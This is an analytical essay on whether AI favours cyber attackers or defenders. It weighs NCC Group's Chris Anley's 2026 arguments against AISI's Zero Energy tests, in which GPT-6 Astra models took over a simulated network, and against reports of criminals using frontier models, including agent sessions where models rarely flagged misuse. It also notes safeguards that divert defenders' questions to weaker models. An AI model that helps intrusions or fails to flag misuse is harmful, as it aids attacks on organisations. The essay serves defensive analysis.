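Finally, defenders have to use the better models. Critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to assure their quality, while attackers need no such assurance. Safeguards that refuse all requests about cyber attacks can also hinder defenders, as can the need to keep source code confidential, which Anley pointed out in 2023. His argument is therefore strong for a large software maker or a security firm, but weak for a small council with an old network and no security staff.

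### What models learn from

Anley next argued that models are "only as good as their training data", and that defenders share what they know while attackers keep their newest tools and techniques secret. The training data should therefore contain more about defence than about the latest methods of attack.

NCC Group's own work partly supports him. The company says its exploit developers wrote several exploits for network devices in 2025 for its consultants to use and kept them internal. But it also published 40 articles, eight technical advisories and 17 new or updated tools that year. Attackers can learn about flaws from the same advisories as defenders, and a model that learns from them can help either side. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, large training datasets have made AI particularly good at finding vulnerabilities in publicly available code, which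 is as useful for attack as for defence.

The argument also assumes that a model cannot get far beyond the examples it has seen. Anley explained ChatGPT's mistakes in a similar way in 2023, but the assumption was weaker by 2026, because developers were getting more of their improvements from further training after the initial stage and from letting models work longer on each problem. A model that can test its ideas against a running program may find an attack that nobody has published. Highly capable states may also have their own attack data, and the NCSC still saw having such data as one condition for getting the most out of AI.

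Most criminals do not need the newest techniques, even if Anley is right about them. NCC Group reported that misconfigured systems and weak passwords or other credentials were still the main causes of the break-ins it analysed in 2025. His argument about new techniques is his weakest, though it may hold for the most advanced attacks by groups without a state's resources.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

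Anley also argued that AI will help both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities, but defenders report and fix them, which leaves less to attack. Martin had made the same point in 2025. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes it too in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, although he expects the benefit to defenders "in the long run". Defenders do have this advantage, because one good repair removes a flaw for every attacker at once.

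A simple model with invented numbers shows why Schneier's qualification is important. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, *p*, of independently finding any one of them. Defenders fix everything they find, which leaves attackers with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. If only half of the users install the fixes, the average user faces 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2).

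| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if everyone installs fixes | Usable flaws if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 18 |
| 40% | 24 | 32 |
| 60% | 24 | 42 |
| 80% | 16 | 48 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

If attackers and defenders improve equally at finding flaws and everyone installs the fixes, the improvement helps attackers at first and starts to help defenders only after both sides can find more than half of the flaws. If half of the users do not install the fixes, the improvement never helps defenders on average.

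The model is too pessimistic about defenders in one respect, because software makers can search their own code before they release it, while attackers often cannot see that code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI's results on source code do not reliably carry over to cases where the attacker lacks the code. If defenders find 80% of the flaws and attackers find 40%, only eight usable flaws remain when everyone installs the fixes.

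Anley's argument is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that every flaw a defender finds gets fixed, but the systems in DARPA's contest found 54 vulnerabilities and repaired 43. It also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers keep adding them, increasingly with the help of AI that makes its own mistakes. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, so people who have not installed it can be worse off than before. The argument is strongest for software that updates itself and weakest for the systems the NCSC expected to fall behind.

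## How his case for defenders fared against the findings of 2026

Anley does not appear to have commented publicly on the question since February 2026. NCC Group published his statement with a disclaimer that the views in it might change, and they may well have, because AI became much better at technical attacks during the year. The findings of the following months therefore test only what he argued in February.

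### A model for selected defenders

Anley argued that defenders have better AI because they can openly use the best frontier models, while attackers have to hide. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic gave some defenders a further advantage when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Mike Maddison, NCC Group's chief executive, wrote in *Claude Mythos questions for your next board agenda* (2026) that there was clear evidence that AI could now find zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, combine them and exploit them. About 50 organisations had access at first, and in June Anthropic was adding roughly 150 more, according to CSO Online's *Beware the ‘son of Mythos,’ security experts warn* (2026).

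An attacker could not get this model by opening an account under a false name, so defenders had a greater advantage than Anley had described. But only about 200 organisations received the model. A small council gains from such a scheme only if one of the partners makes and fixes software that the council uses.

The lead was also short. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Two of Anley's colleagues, though not speaking for him, had expected better AI to give only a temporary head start. Maddison wrote that attackers "will gain tomorrow" the tools that defenders gain today. David Brauchler, a technical director, said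 in the webinar behind NCC Group's *Mythos* (2026) that once somebody sets a record, copycats soon match it.

How long the head start from Mythos lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models trail. In October, the research group Epoch AI measured a gap of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). AISI had already found smaller gaps than the 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations, but warned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If they did, and if Epoch AI's figure holds, the head start ran out in October or November 2026.

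Some attackers didn't wait for open models. Creative Collaboration's *AI finds 10,000 vulnerabilities. China is copying the models* (2026) reports that in May, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find a zero-day and exploit it in a real attack. The criminal used a frontier model to get round two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services add to a password. *IOA State of AI H2 2026* (2026), from the security firm IOActive, cites recovered logs of more than 1,000 AI agent sessions in which one operator targeted at least 14 companies. The models flagged a policy breach about ten times. Anley's argument depends on someone noticing misuse, and here the models mostly did not, though their providers may have had other ways to detect it.

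Developers have since tightened their safeguards. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, but OpenAI also refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky and monitors those accounts more widely.

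Safeguards hinder defenders as well as attackers. When Anthropic's Fable model detects a cyber security question, it passes it to a less capable model, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Ordinary defenders who ask such questions therefore don't get the best AI either. OpenAI vets security teams, offers those it approves a more permissive version of its latest models, and monitors how they use it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). So Anley was right about defenders who pass the vetting, but the rest have a much smaller advantage.

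### Chismon's objection

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot put better AI models to work as freely as attackers can. He gave his reasoning in a post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, which the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported on in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, and automated tools do well when success is that clear. Defensive work often has no such clear result. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. A failed attack may have no further consequences, but defenders work on systems that people are using, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted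 to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

This leaves Anley's claim about better models intact, but it undermines his further claim that better AI "can amplify all of the benefits" for defenders. He gave no argument for the second claim.

Chismon is most convincing about live networks. His argument is less convincing for source code, where defenders looking for flaws can test a suspected exploit on a spare copy, just as an attacker would, without disrupting anyone's service. He also leaves out risks that attackers face. A clumsy attempt can alert the victim or waste an exploit that took months to develop, and the attacker may not be able to tell that anyone has noticed.

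Other NCSC officials were more hopeful. Richard Horne, its head, thought models like Mythos could be a "net positive" for defence if properly secured, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. Witts (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* that Paul Chichester, its director of operations, said in June that the UK government was using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken "weeks or months" to uncover. Chichester was talking about finding flaws, where Chismon's objection is weakest, so both can be right.

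Chismon advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. For more ambitious uses, he suggested judging an action's risk by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He acknowledged that nobody had yet made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on, although the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book.

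### Attacks that the models worked out themselves

Anley also argued that defenders share what they know while attackers keep their newest techniques secret, so models should learn more about defence. That secrecy matters much less if a model can devise new techniques on its own. The best evidence that some models can do this comes from AISI's tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

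AISI built the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security. The network simulates that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a route for the models to find in earlier tests, but it planted none in this one. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the corporate, management and research parts of the company each had their own installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that blocks malicious programs, and a dedicated machine for administrators.

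Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems and no internet access. It had to gain control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use in place of the password. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
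|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

For Anley's argument, how the models got in matters more than how fast they did it. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of protocols and operating systems. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. ChatGPT was far less capable in 2023, when it reported a command injection in code that one added line had made safe.

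The models were in one sense only as good as their training data, because everything they knew about cryptography and operating systems came from some kind of training. But most of that knowledge is public, and defenders publish much of it. Anley's argument depends on secrecy about attack tools holding models back from new attacks, and that secrecy didn't hold back either Astra model on Zero Energy.

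The network was easier than a well-defended real one in several ways:

- AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user of the public versions would get much less help.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- AISI had turned off some Windows protections for login secrets because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
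- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

The router mistake weakens the result as a test of breaking in from outside, although real networks contain such mistakes too. AISI says the models effectively started with a foothold, and it plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately. The lack of a security team is a more serious limit, because the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection. AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved them.

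Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, because both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite", so Anley may still be right about the most advanced attacks.

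Steven van der Baan, an NCC Group consultant, made a related argument in July, before AISI's test. Mitchell (2026), in *NCC Group says human testers still vital in AI security*, reported his view that AI can map patterns from its training data but misses flaws that depend on how a particular business works. Van der Baan gave the example of an online shop whose checkout accepted the same discount code repeatedly. A human tester found the flaw after automated tools had found nothing significant. This is a good reason to keep human testers, whose work NCC Group sells, but a weaker reason to expect AI to favour defenders, because an attacker's AI would presumably miss the same flaws.

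The NCSC responded the day AISI published, in Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. Defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, but that helps only if they respond in time. The NCSC expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

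In May 2025 the NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would fully automate an advanced attack by 2027. Zero Energy was a simulation, so that forecast may still prove correct, but it looks much less certain than it did.

### Record patching and slow installation

Anley's remaining argument was that defenders report and fix the flaws they find, which leaves less to attack. AI helped them find more in 2026. Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, where earlier tests with Anthropic's Claude Opus had found 22 (Wired-Gov, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, 2026). Nobody disclosed how serious the 271 were, so only the counts can be compared.

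Software makers also fixed more flaws, and by late September 2026 they had issued patches at record rates, as Alexander Martin reported. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that frontier AI could transform attack and defence within months rather than years. The increase in patching is what one would expect if Anley's argument is right, but it does not show that software has become safer overall, because nobody can count the flaws that remain.

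The benefit also depends on how fast users install the patches. In an invented example, a company needs 14 days to install each patch, and attackers need five days to turn a patch into an exploit. The company is exposed for nine days per patch, or 900 days over 100 patches. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and doubles the number of patches, the total rises to 13 days for each of 200 patches, or 2,600 days. A company that installs every patch within a day has no such exposure in either case. These figures leave out the benefit of closing flaws that attackers might have found unaided, so the slow company may still be better off with the patches, though it gains far less than the fast one.

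Anley's colleagues saw installing fixes as the main difficulty. Andy Davis, NCC Group's research director, called Mythos "a genuine step change" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though less apocalyptic than some headlines suggested. Brauchler called it "an evolution, not a revolution", but warned that defenders would be "left in the dust" unless they could fix flaws as fast as AI found them. Many organisations already had a long backlog of unfixed flaws, and the speakers saw little use in adding to it.

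In December the NCSC advised patching internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)". Chismon's argument helps explain why that is hard. A software maker can test a fix before releasing it, but a hospital or a bank has to install it on machines that people are using, and somebody has to take the blame if they stop working. Chismon's objection therefore weakens Anley's case about fixing flaws more than Anley's case about access to models. AI has sped up the technical work, but it has probably made much less difference to the work that depends on managers and maintenance schedules.

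### Attackers' speed and competence

Anley expected AI-run attacks to show up in incident data as faster and more competent attackers. According to Alexander Martin, nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable with the rise in patching by 22 September 2026. This counts against the more alarming predictions, but it doesn't quite test Anley's, because attackers could become faster and more competent without attacking more often. A smaller rise in attacks could also have gone unnoticed.

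One explanation is that the most capable models were still largely out of criminals' reach, which would support Anley. Another is that most criminals did not need them, because weak passwords and old flaws still let them in. The second explanation fits what happened over the summer, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly through basic methods such as using exposed login details. Those incidents also show that AI can get into systems outside a simulation, although no criminal was behind them.

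There is some evidence that attackers are getting faster. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), based partly on incidents that the security company handled, concludes that AI is helping both attackers and defenders move faster. Faster attackers are one half of Anley's signal, but Sophos, like NCC Group, profits from concern about attacks. IOActive reports that the delay between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use has shrunk to almost nothing. But one of its sources is an analysis of trends in 2023 by the security firm Mandiant, so the delay was already shrinking before AI was much good at writing exploits. Better evidence would be how long attackers take to steal data after breaking in, measured in the same way before and after Mythos.

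Anley had in mind cases like the operator who targeted at least 14 companies and the criminal who found a zero-day with AI. These cases show that attackers have begun to use AI for technical work, which he had expected "at some point". Two cases are too few to show up in an average, as he also foresaw.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses current trends and the threat up to 2028, extending the agency's forecast by a year. In early November, the NCSC also warned publicly in *Cyber chief* that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The headline on the page of Chapman's (2026) *NCSC warns UK will face AI-powered cyber attacks by 2028* describes such an attack as "likely". On the official scale, that word means a probability of 55–75%, though a headline writer may not have meant it so exactly.

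In May 2025 the NCSC saw only a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. Its new warning is about attacks themselves, and the agency blames "tech on the cheap", years of underinvestment that left old weaknesses for AI to find. The NCSC called for urgent investment, and Woollacott (2026) reported in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that firms still needed to improve their basic security.

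The advantages Anley sees for defenders help the owners of such systems least. Maddison pointed out in April that critical infrastructure operators have long put stability and availability first, which makes frequent patching difficult. In December, the NCSC advised owners of internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor to replace them or take them offline, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.
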